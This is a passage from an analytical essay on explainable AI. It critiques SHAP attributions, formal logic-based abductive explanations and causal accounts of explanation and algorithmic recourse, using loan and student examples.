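| 3 (sciences) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Honours status can join four different sets. With three features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to joining the empty set or the full pair and 1/6 to joining a single feature:

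| Already fixed | Value before | Value after adding honours | Change | Weight | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| Urban | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| Sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| Urban and sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

The weighted changes add up to 0. Learning that the student is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities if the student might be in the arts, and raises it if the student is known to be in the sciences.

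The other features make no difference once honours status is fixed, so only the orderings in which they come before it contribute to their scores. Urban background raises the expected number from 17/12 to 5/3 when it comes first, and changes nothing after sciences, so its score is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Sciences lowers the expected number by 11/12 when it comes first and by 7/6 after urban background, so its score is −11/36 − 7/36 = −1/2. The three scores add up to −5/12, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average of 17/12, so the sum property holds even though honours status, which alone determines the prediction, scores 0.

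Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading when a relevant feature scores zero or an irrelevant one doesn't. They count a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to no abductive explanation, meaning a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Their criticism therefore relies on a rival account of explanation. In this case, though, changing the inputs also supports it. Removing the student's honours status changes the prediction from 1 to 0, while changing the household, the field or both has no effect.

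The scores also depend on predictions for students very different from this one. Under Marques-Silva and Huang's general formula, the score for honours status is 1/2 − (a + 2b)/36, where a and b are the predictions for non-urban and urban arts students without honours. With a = 4 and b = 7, the score is 0. If the college changed these predictions to 2 and 3, the score would rise to 0.28 and honours status would move from last place to first, even though the model's predictions for honours students would stay the same.

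One possible objection is that 4 and 7 were chosen to make the effects cancel. The same researchers therefore examined all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features to see how common such cases are. Marques-Silva (2026), in the talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reports that in 62 per cent of the functions an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 12 per cent a relevant feature scored zero for at least one input. His totals imply that the first problem arises for at most 10 per cent of individual inputs across all the functions, and the second for at most 4 per cent. The study covered every logically possible function rather than a sample of trained models, so these percentages can't show how often SHAP misleads in practice.

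### The choice of value function

Shapley's theorem gives no reason to prefer expected output to any other value function. Lundberg and Lee state their result only "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, for a fixed way of switching features on and off. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) point out in *The Explanation Game* that each value function produces its own Shapley values, all of which satisfy the axioms.

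The axioms alone exclude almost no attributions. Any scores for the refused applicant that add up to −0.33 can be Shapley values, such as +0.10 for income, −0.43 for debt and 0 for missed payments. If the value of a set of features is defined as the sum of their scores, each feature adds exactly its own score to every set it joins, so that score is its Shapley value. The axioms rule out attributions only when someone restricts the value function, just as van Fraassen's account allowed explanations by astral influence until someone restricted the relevance relation.

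Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common value functions:

- The **conditional** value is the expected output among inputs that share the fixed features.
- The **interventional** value keeps the fixed features and fills in the others from reference data, ignoring any correlation between them.
- The **single-reference** value fills in the others from one chosen input.

The conditional and interventional values are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Suppose the loan application also includes a postcode, which the network ignores, and everyone in this applicant's area earns €30,000, which is €4,000 below the average. Under the conditional value, learning either the postcode or the income lowers the expected score by 0.04, and learning the other then adds nothing, so each gets −0.02. Under the interventional value, income gets −0.04 and the postcode gets 0.

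The interventional value is better for an auditor who wants to know what the network uses, while the conditional value is better for someone who wants to know what the postcode reveals about an applicant's likely score. However, the interventional value may pair this postcode with incomes that nobody there has, and the network's output for such impossible applicants may be meaningless. According to Sarpong and Commey, SHAP's general-purpose estimator uses the interventional value by default, while its version for decision trees offers both.

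If the higher-earning neighbour is the only reference, income receives the entire difference of −0.15. In van Fraassen's terms, choosing a value function means choosing both a contrast and the kind of answer that counts as relevant. A theory of explanation would have to justify that choice, but SHAP users usually accept a default.

SHAP's critics also blame the choice of value function. Marques-Silva says in his talk that the theory of Shapley values itself is not incorrect. The features in the student example are independent, so switching between the conditional and interventional value functions would not help. He and his colleagues instead propose corrected SHAP scores, whose value function gives a set of features 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't.

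### Axioms of division and axioms of explanation

Van Batenburg sees an advantage in the axiomatic approach because people can judge a method by its axioms without understanding its formula. This helps only if the axioms are reasonable requirements for an explanation. The dummy axiom is the most plausible, since it gives no weight to irrelevant features such as owning a cat. Symmetry is also plausible, at least for describing the model, but two features may be interchangeable in the model even though one causes the other in the world.

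Efficiency is harder to defend. Ann and Ben's earnings have to go to someone, but there may be no fact about how much of an output belongs to each feature. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. If the reference is (0, 0), each feature gets a half. If it is (1, 0), the second feature gets everything. They consider both results valid because they answer different questions. But the same formula gives the area of a rectangle, and few people would say that half the area is due to the length. On Woodward's account, one can explain the area by stating how it changes with each side, and those effects don't have to add up to the total.

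Additivity is convenient for a bank that averages the scores of two networks, since it can then average the attributions as well. It makes less sense for the decision to lend or refuse, because two decisions don't add up to a third. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) examines a similar case in database research, where Shapley values measure how responsible each stored fact is for a query's answer. For yes-or-no queries, the usual value function gives a set of facts 1 if it produces the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Bienvenu and colleagues translated the four axioms into this setting and found only two clearly desirable and one of the others nonsensical.

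They then designed a different measure, based on the smallest sets of facts that are enough to produce the answer, and proved that every version of it is also the Shapley value of some game. Their criticism applies less to queries that return a number, because there is a quantity to divide and its unit is clear. It therefore applies less to the loan score than to the refusal.

Even where the Shapley axioms are acceptable, they may not suit the purpose. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the axioms don't guarantee a good choice of features for building a model. The cooperative game used to compute the values also has to match what the developer wants the selected features to achieve.

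### Attempts to unify attribution methods

Some researchers have looked for a foundation in what existing methods share. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) notes that many methods simulate removing features and measure the effect. It describes each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), fits 26 methods into this scheme and shows that each has an underlying function that assigns a value to every set of features.

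The scheme makes it possible to change one choice and keep the others. The student example has the same value function throughout the following table, with three ways of summarising it:

| Summary | Honours | Urban | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full set | +1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one feature to the empty set | −5/12 | +1/4 | −11/12 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 0 | +1/12 | −1/2 |

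Removing one feature at a time, with the same value function, gives all the credit to honours status. The fault that Marques-Silva attributes to the value function therefore comes partly from the averaging. He and Huang had already acknowledged this in 2024, when they wrote that the scores are misleading because the formula counts every possible subset and because it uses the numerical size of the outputs. But removing one feature at a time fails when either of two features would be enough to guarantee an output, because removing just one changes nothing and both score zero.

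Covert and colleagues relate feature removal to subtractive counterfactual reasoning, a term from psychology for imagining a situation with something taken away. They find it remarkable that so many researchers arrived at the same idea somewhat independently, and suggest that psychology may explain why. That could give some support to the intuition behind ad hoc methods, but the framework was fitted to existing methods and doesn't determine which way of removing a feature is right.

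Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, published in July 2026, also covers methods that use gradients or pass scores backwards through a network. It distinguishes methods by five mathematical choices:

- the value function, which determines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference, which determines what the input is compared with;
- the path from the reference to the input, for methods that add up gradients along the way;
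- the perturbation distribution, which determines which altered inputs count as nearby, as in LIME;
- the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method passes back from layer to layer.

Such a common language can reveal connections between methods. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input, is the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of Shapley's rule for continuous quantities. The taxonomy also explains much of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices, and they cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as evidence that some disagreement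 is unavoidable.

This is a good case for a shared formalism, but not for a shared definition or test of explanation. Sarpong and Commey say users should make the choices that match their question, but their taxonomy doesn't identify the question a refused applicant is asking.

### Whether the fault lies in the scores or in their reading

Sarpong and Commey's position also supplies the best defence of SHAP, which is that the scores correctly measure what their definition specifies and the mistake is to read them as something else. On this view, the zero for honours status means that learning it changes the expected number of activities by an average of zero across all orders in which one might learn the three facts. This is true, but it doesn't imply that honours status is irrelevant to the prediction. The dummy axiom requires a zero for every irrelevant feature, but a relevant feature can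 also score zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reply that supporters had already given the scores a meaning. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to individual predictions in 2010 and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. The scores for urban background and sciences contradict that claim only if "influence" means influence on this student's prediction, since both features affect predictions for other students. But Marques-Silva also quotes a stronger claim from the same paper, that the contributions will reflect "any effect the features might have" on the output. That claim is false, because honours status affects the output and gets zero. Users who read a zero as "no effect" were following early advocates' own interpretation of the method.

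The defence also applies only to exact scores. Marques-Silva and Huang cite their own experiments, in which the estimates of tools like SHAP had almost no correlation with the exact values for classifiers with more features. If that result holds widely, many published scores don't measure what the definition specifies.

Supporters of SHAP can also point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who credit it with significant discoveries in science, engineering and business, and note that Lundberg and Lee's paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. They argue that popularity can't establish rigour, and want the most significant conclusions drawn from SHAP reassessed. Their examples prove that a score can mislead, but not that any particular discovery was wrong. A discovery confirmed by a separate experiment no longer depends on the score that suggested it.

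As a remedy, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions that researchers should report along with their attributions. This would help other researchers interpret the scores, but it would help a loan officer less. A loan officer who saw a zero beside a feature would probably conclude that the feature hadn't mattered, regardless of any accompanying note about value functions.

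## Logical guarantees as a basis for explanation

SHAP's critics judge whether a feature is relevant by using abductive explanations, which come from formal XAI. Researchers in this branch of the field translate a trained model into logical formulas, then use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, to prove facts about the model's behaviour. The resulting explanations come with a guarantee that SHAP and LIME do not provide, but they take more computing and depend on an account of explanation that is open to objections.

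### Sufficient features and minimal changes

Suppose a classifier κ assigns the class c to an input v. A set of features X is sufficient for that output if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any of its features. Conversely, a set of features Y can change the output if

there is an input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

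It is a minimal change set if no smaller set within it can change the output. Papers on logic call this a contrastive explanation.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates both definitions with the function "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃". A lender using this rule might approve anyone who has both a steady job and savings, or who has a guarantor. The first row below is the paper's example with these labels, and the second adds an applicant who has all three.

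| Applicant has | Decision | Abductive explanations | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job only | Refused | {savings, guarantor} | {savings}, {guarantor} |
| Job, savings and guarantor | Approved | {guarantor}, {job, savings} | {guarantor, job}, {guarantor, savings} |

The refusal follows from the lack of both savings and a guarantor, and gaining either would reverse it. The approval has two separate guarantees, so reversing it requires breaking both.

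In each row, either column can be derived from the other by finding minimal hitting sets. A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. The minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations {guarantor} and {job, savings} are {guarantor, job} and {guarantor, savings}, which are the two minimal change sets. The minimal hitting sets of these change sets are the original two abductive explanations.

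For every classifier, a set of features is sufficient for the output exactly when it includes at least one feature from every change set. If an abductive explanation shared no feature with some change set, someone could change the output while every feature in the explanation stayed fixed, so the explanation wouldn't guarantee the output. Conversely, fixing a set that includes a feature from every change set leaves no change set completely free to vary, so the output can't change. Programs use this duality to list all the explanations of both kinds.

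Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, describe a simple way to find one abductive explanation. The program starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, the solver looks for an input that agrees on the features still fixed but gets a different output. If there is none, the feature stays free; otherwise the program fixes it again. This takes one solver call per feature, whereas finding the explanation with the fewest features is probably much harder.

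### The deductive model with irrelevancies removed

An abductive explanation has nearly the same form as Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model. The formulas describing the classifier correspond to the laws, the fixed feature values correspond to the particular conditions, and the output follows logically from the two together. Létoffé and colleagues show that abductive explanations are a case of logic-based abduction, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation when combined with a background theory.

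The new definition also fixes two faults of the old model. Minimality excludes irrelevant conditions. Being a man is enough to guarantee that John Jones won't become pregnant, so the explanation omits the pills, and the loan applicant's cat is excluded for the same reason. Only input features can serve as hypotheses, so nobody can explain a debt by deriving it from the score. But the definition stipulates that explanations run from inputs to outputs, so it doesn't account for why the flagpole explains the shadow and not the reverse.

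An abductive explanation can also be short even if the model has a million weights, because the solver handles the derivation and the reader sees only the features. The reader learns that these feature values guarantee a refusal, but not how the network computes the refusal from them.

### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues use the same idea to repair SHAP. Their corrected scores assign a set of features 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, so a feature gets credit for each ordering in which adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. This way of scoring comes from the study of voting power, where a voter has more power the more often their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

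For the lender's second applicant, the guarantor completes a sufficient set in four of the six possible orderings, and the job and the savings in one each, so their scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In the earlier honours student example, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0.

Létoffé and colleagues require three properties of a value function, and theirs has all three. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Replacing the model's output values doesn't change the scores, as long as every output that differed from the one being explained still does. The scores also make sense when the outputs are categories with no numerical value. The predictions of 4 and 7 for arts students therefore no longer cancel out the score for honours status. But the new scores still divide a fixed total among the features, and the guarantor's score of 2/3 is a fact about orderings that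 would mean little to an applicant.

Estimating these scores means testing many sets of features for sufficiency, which is too slow for a complex model. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore built a tool, nuSHAP, that tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the case on those features gets the same output as the case. They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, using five kinds of model and giving both tools the same samples. They compared the tools' rankings of the top five features using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the highest ranks the most weight.

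Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0.05 on one with 85 features and 0 on the digits. Létoffé and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, since some individual cases reached 0.97. However, the iris data has only four features, and any two rankings of four features overlap a good deal.

The comparison shows that the tools often disagree, but it doesn't show which is right. Marques-Silva and colleagues say that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but this guarantee holds only under their own definition of "misleading", which is based on logical relevance. They also acknowledge that their sample-based explanations are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. The difference could be large for the digits, where the sample had about 2,900 images of 784 pixels each. Few of those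 images would match a given digit on more than a handful of pixels, so a set of pixels could easily appear sufficient in the sample without being sufficient for the model.

### Heuristic explanations checked by a solver

Researchers have also used solvers to check other methods, such as Anchors, which comes from the developers of LIME. Anchors produces if-then rules and tests them on sampled inputs. For a pit viper that a model had classified as a reptile, it gave the rule that the model classifies an animal as a reptile if it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. Ignatiev and colleagues showed in 2019 that a toad in the same dataset fits this rule, yet the model classified it as an amphibian. The corrected rule is that the animal has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs.

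They then trained boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on five datasets. For every distinct input, they checked whether the explanations from Anchors and LIME guaranteed the model's output. LIME ranks features without choosing a set, so they set it to return as many features as a known abductive explanation contained.

| Dataset | Inputs | Anchors: no guarantee | LIME: no guarantee | Average size of abductive explanation |
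|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.4 features |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 4.2 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 4.4 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 6.0 |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 9.0 |

Anchors failed most often where a guarantee needed the most features, as you would expect from a method that prefers short rules. It did no better on images. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Anchors gave sufficient explanations for 25 per cent of handwritten digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, while a method based on formal verification gave them every time. The test covered only images within a set distance of the original.

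The theory-driven methods easily win by a logical standard, but that standard comes from the theory itself. The verified method scores 100 per cent because it computes sufficiency, while LIME was never meant to find sufficient sets and Anchors is meant only to find rules that hold with high probability. A rule with one exception in a thousand fails this test, though it might work perfectly well for a loan officer.

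The results still matter. Anyone can check the model's prediction for the toad without accepting a theory of explanation, and a user who read the rule as a guarantee would be wrong. Anchors has also done badly by a standard closer to its own. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) measured how often rules held for decision trees, and reports that Anchors' rules were neither precise nor short.

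### Inputs that never occur

The solver checks every combination of feature values, including some that never occur, such as an unmarried husband. An otherwise good explanation fails if even one of these impossible combinations is an exception to it. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by extracting rules from the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married", and making the solver ignore inputs that break them. On average, the rules were more than 99 per cent accurate on data held back for testing.

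They applied the rules to 62 versions of 24 datasets and three kinds of model: lists of if-then rules, boosted trees and simplified neural networks. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the three kinds of model.

| Method | Correct over all combinations | Correct over combinations the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 49–73% | 92–95% |
| Anchors | 7–24% | 70–74% |
| LIME | 6–38% | 31–61% |

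Many of the apparent errors therefore involved inputs that probably never occur. SHAP's lead may partly reflect the size of its explanations, because Yu and colleagues included every feature whose score favoured the decision, and a larger set is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features.

The rules also shorten abductive explanations. For the neural networks trained on the Adult data, the smallest explanations shrank from an average of 7.5 features to 3.0. Minimal change sets grew from 1.4 features to 2.2, because some changes are possible only together. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". Changing his marital status to "married" would reverse the prediction, but under the rules his relationship would have to change too.

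This answers the objection only if the rules are true. A rule that holds throughout the training data may exclude an unusual but real applicant. Yu and colleagues therefore identify the rules behind each explanation, so that a user can reject the explanation if a rule looks wrong. An auditor worried about fraud may also want to know how the model treats impossible applications.

### Explanations too long to read

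Explanations with logical guarantees often need many features, whereas people usually pick one or two causes. In 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues on small neural networks with 7 to 60 inputs, abductive explanations contained 20 features on average. For handwritten digits, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports an average of 204 out of 784 pixels when the program stopped after 100 seconds.

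The bank's formula has the same problem on a small scale. If income, debt and missed payments can take any ordinary value, changing any one of them could bring the refused applicant up to 0.50, so the only abductive explanation is the whole application.

One remedy is to restrict the guarantee to similar inputs. Suppose it covers only applicants whose income is within €10,000 of this applicant's, whose debt is within €5,000 and whose number of missed payments differs by at most one. Then the missed payments and the debt together guarantee a refusal, since an extra €10,000 of income could raise the score only to 0.48. The missed payments and the income together also guarantee a refusal. Each explanation is now one feature shorter, but somebody has to choose the distances.

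Another remedy is to accept a high probability in place of certainty. A probabilistic abductive explanation fixes enough features for the output to stay the same in, say, 95 per cent of cases. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* reports that for most of the decision-tree predictions tested, such explanations had about five to nine features. However, the user must choose a distribution over inputs to define the probability, which is much the same choice as with SHAP's value function.

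Minimal change sets are much shorter, averaging about two features in the 2026 experiments and usually containing just one. But a small change set can also be an adversarial example, an alteration that tricks the model. It may then show that the model is fragile without giving a sensible reason for its output. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore add the features that must stay the same to guarantee the new output. The lender could tell the refused applicant, "If you build up some savings and keep your job, we will approve you with or without a guarantor." For the neural networks, though, adding these features made the explanations long again, with an average of 23 features that had to either change or stay the same.

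### Computing cost and model size

Verifying a neural network can take time that grows exponentially with its size. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons to form a smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. This cut the time by 36 to 56 per cent, but explaining a traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average, compared with 0.14 seconds for Anchors.

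With larger networks, the solver often runs out of time before it can settle whether a feature matters. The usual procedure keeps such features in the explanation to be safe. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show that, for a digit classifier with about 230,000 non-linear units, this produces an explanation that covers much of the image and tells the reader very little. They instead separate the pixels for which the solver found a change in the output from those it couldn't settle. In their example, the first group is small and points to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

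The size of model that researchers can handle in 2026 depends on the guarantee they want:

- **Over all possible inputs:** Ignatiev and colleagues explained boosted trees with 50 trees per class in about 1.5 seconds on average, but their neural networks had at most 1,121 parameters.
- **Within a set distance of one input:** De Palma and colleagues reached networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear units, and *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) includes an image classifier with 693,802 parameters.
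- **Over a sample of inputs:** the size of the model hardly matters, because the program only needs its recorded outputs.

Large language models have billions of parameters, far too many for either of the first two guarantees to be computed. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that verification does "not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". Its method is much faster, but it works on networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, as the bank's formula does. The guarantee is therefore easiest to compute for models that are already fairly readable, where people need it least.

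### The missing audience

None of these definitions mentions the person who receives the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues call interpretability subjective and treat it as brevity. Yu and colleagues likewise describe their shorter explanations as "presumably easier to interpret by humans", but their experiments measured size, speed and correctness and did not test this assumption.

A defender can reply that logic should determine which explanations are true of the model and leave the choice among them to psychology. The definitions leave some room for the user's question, since a user can ask for a change to a particular class, which supplies a foil. The duality also makes it possible to list every correct answer. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes formal XAI a test of correctness and not a complete account of explanation. The refused applicant has two minimal change sets,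 savings and a guarantor. If a relative is willing to guarantee the loan, the guarantor is far more useful, but the lender's rule contains no information about relatives.

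## The claim that all explanation of AI is causal

Logical guarantees describe how a lender's model treats an application, but not how applicants acquire their savings, which a causal model can include. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, makes the much stronger claim that every question in XAI is causal. Some critics complain that XAI has no ground truth. Karimi replies that the causal model governing the system is the ground truth, although it is hard to find. If Karimi is right, XAI has both a shared formalism and a shared test of correctness.

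Others connect causality and XAI more loosely. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) finds three views in the literature: that XAI suffers from a lack of causality, that XAI can suggest causal experiments worth running, and that causality must come before XAI. Some who hold the last view treat access to a causal model as an explanation in itself, and Karimi holds a strong version of this position.

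### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has observed variables, background variables that stand for everything left out, an equation that produces each observed variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with a new lender:

savings = 0.3 × income + U

approved if income + 5 × savings is at least $225,000

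Here U is a background variable, averaging zero, that covers everything else affecting a person's savings. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000, so the lender refuses. Judea Pearl, who developed this framework, distinguished three kinds of query that one can answer with such a model.

| Query | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Do applicants with $30,000 in savings get loans? | Usually, because they typically earn about $100,000 |
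| Intervening | Who would get a loan if a benefactor set everyone's savings to $30,000? | Anyone earning at least $75,000 |
| Counterfactual | Would this applicant have got the loan on an income of $85,000? | Yes |

The intervention replaces the savings equation with a fixed value and leaves incomes unchanged. The counterfactual takes three steps. Abduction calculates the applicant's own U, which is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500. Action sets income to $85,000. Prediction recalculates the rest, so savings rise to $28,000 and the total is exactly $225,000. An average person with that income would have only $25,500 in savings and would be refused, so the answer depends on this applicant's U.

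### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi sorts the questions of XAI into three pairs and matches each pair to a kind of query:

- **Data (observing):** what explains the distribution of the data, and what underlying factors generate it?
- **Model (intervening):** how does the model turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
- **Decision (counterfactual):** why did the model make this decision, and why would it differ for another input?

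Karimi defines an answer as "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. One theorem is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions. The other is that it is necessary, because a model with a different equation or a different distribution of background variables gets at least one of them wrong.

The sufficiency theorem follows almost immediately from the definition, since the true model's answers trivially match themselves. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers approximate but rarely have. But people can count a classifier's mistakes without referring to the Bayes classifier, so it is informative to learn that no classifier makes fewer mistakes than the Bayes classifier does. Karimi's theorem has no such independent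 measure of success. It relies on the known fact that a structural causal model determines the answers to Pearl's three kinds of query, and it doesn't establish that people want these answers when they ask for an explanation.

The theorem also assumes that there are no hidden confounders, meaning unobserved common causes. This assumption matters little to someone who already has the full model, because the model could include them, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to learn the model from data.

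A more serious assumption is that there is a unique true model. Karimi later grants that "no single 'correct' variable decomposition exists universally". For example, one analyst might treat savings as one variable while another separates cash from a pension. An answer can match the true model only after somebody has chosen the variables, and a theory of explanation ought to help with that choice.

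*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) shows with an example that even the true model may not determine a counterfactual outcome with certainty. If the lender had recorded only that the applicant's savings were below $30,000, nobody could calculate U exactly, and the model could give only a probability of approval at the higher income.

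### The necessity proof

The necessity theorem depends on the assumption that the six questions are a "separating family", meaning that any two different causal models in the class under consideration yield different answers to at least one question. Given Karimi's definition of a correct answer, this assumption restates the theorem, because a model that differs from the true one must yield a different, and therefore wrong, answer to at least one question.

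The assumption can also fail. Suppose one model measures U in dollars and another in thousands of dollars, with the savings equation adjusted to match. The models have different savings equations and different distributions for U, but they give the same answer to every query about income, savings and approval. The theorem holds only if the class excludes such pairs or counts them as one model.

In the full proof, in an appendix, Karimi tries to show something stronger, question by question: that nobody can answer any of the six without causal information. For the question about the distribution of the data, Karimi gives three structures that supposedly produce similar associations between X and Y: a common cause Z, a chain from X through Z to Y, and a collider, in which X and Y both cause Z. Including the collider is a mistake, because it leaves X and Y independent unless one looks only at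 cases with a particular value of Z.

The other two structures are enough to make the point, but a note at the end of the proof undermines it. There, Karimi concedes that models with different causal graphs can share the same observed distribution, in which case the two questions about data cannot distinguish them. By the paper's own definition, a wrong causal model can therefore yield correct answers to both questions.

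### Questions about the model alone

In the part of the proof about how the AI model transforms inputs into outputs, Karimi writes as if researchers had only records of past inputs and outputs, and warns of hidden common causes and reverse causation. But the lender has the model, so its staff can enter any income and savings and see the result. Because they choose the inputs, no hidden cause can influence both the inputs and the output.

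Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this precise by distinguishing a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. They show that SHAP's interventional value function is the expected output of a model f after an intervention, written "do", on the features in a set T:

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The only causal knowledge you need to compute it is that the inputs cause the output. You don't need to know how income affects savings in the real world.

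*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead keeps the real-world links between features. If savings stay fixed, an extra $1,000 of income adds $1,000 to the total, which describes how the lender's formula treats income. If savings grow by $300 as a result of the extra income, the total rises by $2,500, which is what a raise would do for an applicant.

Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability as exact causal discovery on a network's computation graph, and could reply that the network's own computation is a causal model. Explanation would then still require a causal model, but only in the sense that explaining a network requires the network itself.

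The claim that a causal model is sufficient for explanation becomes less plausible, because the owner of a network already has this causal model in full, including every weight, and still needs an explanation. Karimi accepts that nobody can follow billions of components and calls for causal abstraction, which groups them into a few meaningful variables. Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

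### Advice that ignores causes

The case for causal models is much stronger when people want to act on an explanation. Researchers use the term "algorithmic recourse" for the actions that would let someone reverse an unfavourable decision. A method that treats features as independent would recommend that the refused applicant earn $100,000 or save $30,000. The causal model shows that an income of $85,000 would be enough, because earning more would also increase the applicant's savings.

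Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is $1,000 a month, and an applicant earns $1,000 and spends $500. A method that ignores causal links would recommend earning $500 more. But if people spend a share α of each extra dollar, the applicant needs a raise of $500 / (1 − α), and no raise is enough if α is 1 or above. If α is one half, the recommended raise widens the gap to only $750, and the applicant needs a raise of $1,000 to qualify.

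Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proved that advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if the features it changes don't affect any others. They also compared this non-causal method with a causal one on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the non-causal method recommended waiting six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the non-causal advice required changes that were on average 39 per cent larger when the lender's model was a logistic regression and 65 per cent larger when it was a decision tree.

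These figures favour the causal method by design. It searches a wider set of actions, so if its equations are right, its advice can never require more effort than the other method's. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera fitted those equations to the data by linear regression and did not test the advice on real applicants.

The later study by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues shows how much can go wrong at that step. They simulated loan applicants with seven features, so they knew the true equations, but gave causal methods only the causal graph and a sample of data. The table shows the share of applicants for whom the advice would have worked.

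| Source of the equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear fit | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Flexible fit (kernel regression) | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging over possible equations made the advice more cautious, and following it took between 6 and 14 per cent more effort than following advice based on the true equations. The study didn't include non-causal methods, because it was unclear whether they should let the other features change or count the effort of holding them fixed. The published results therefore show that causal advice can take less effort and that poor causal equations can make it fail, but not how often causal or non-causal advice would work for real borrowers.

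The same paper contains a better argument for necessity than Karimi's theorem. It proves that if the changed features affect others, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. The standard here is whether the advice reverses the decision, which doesn't depend on any theory of explanation.

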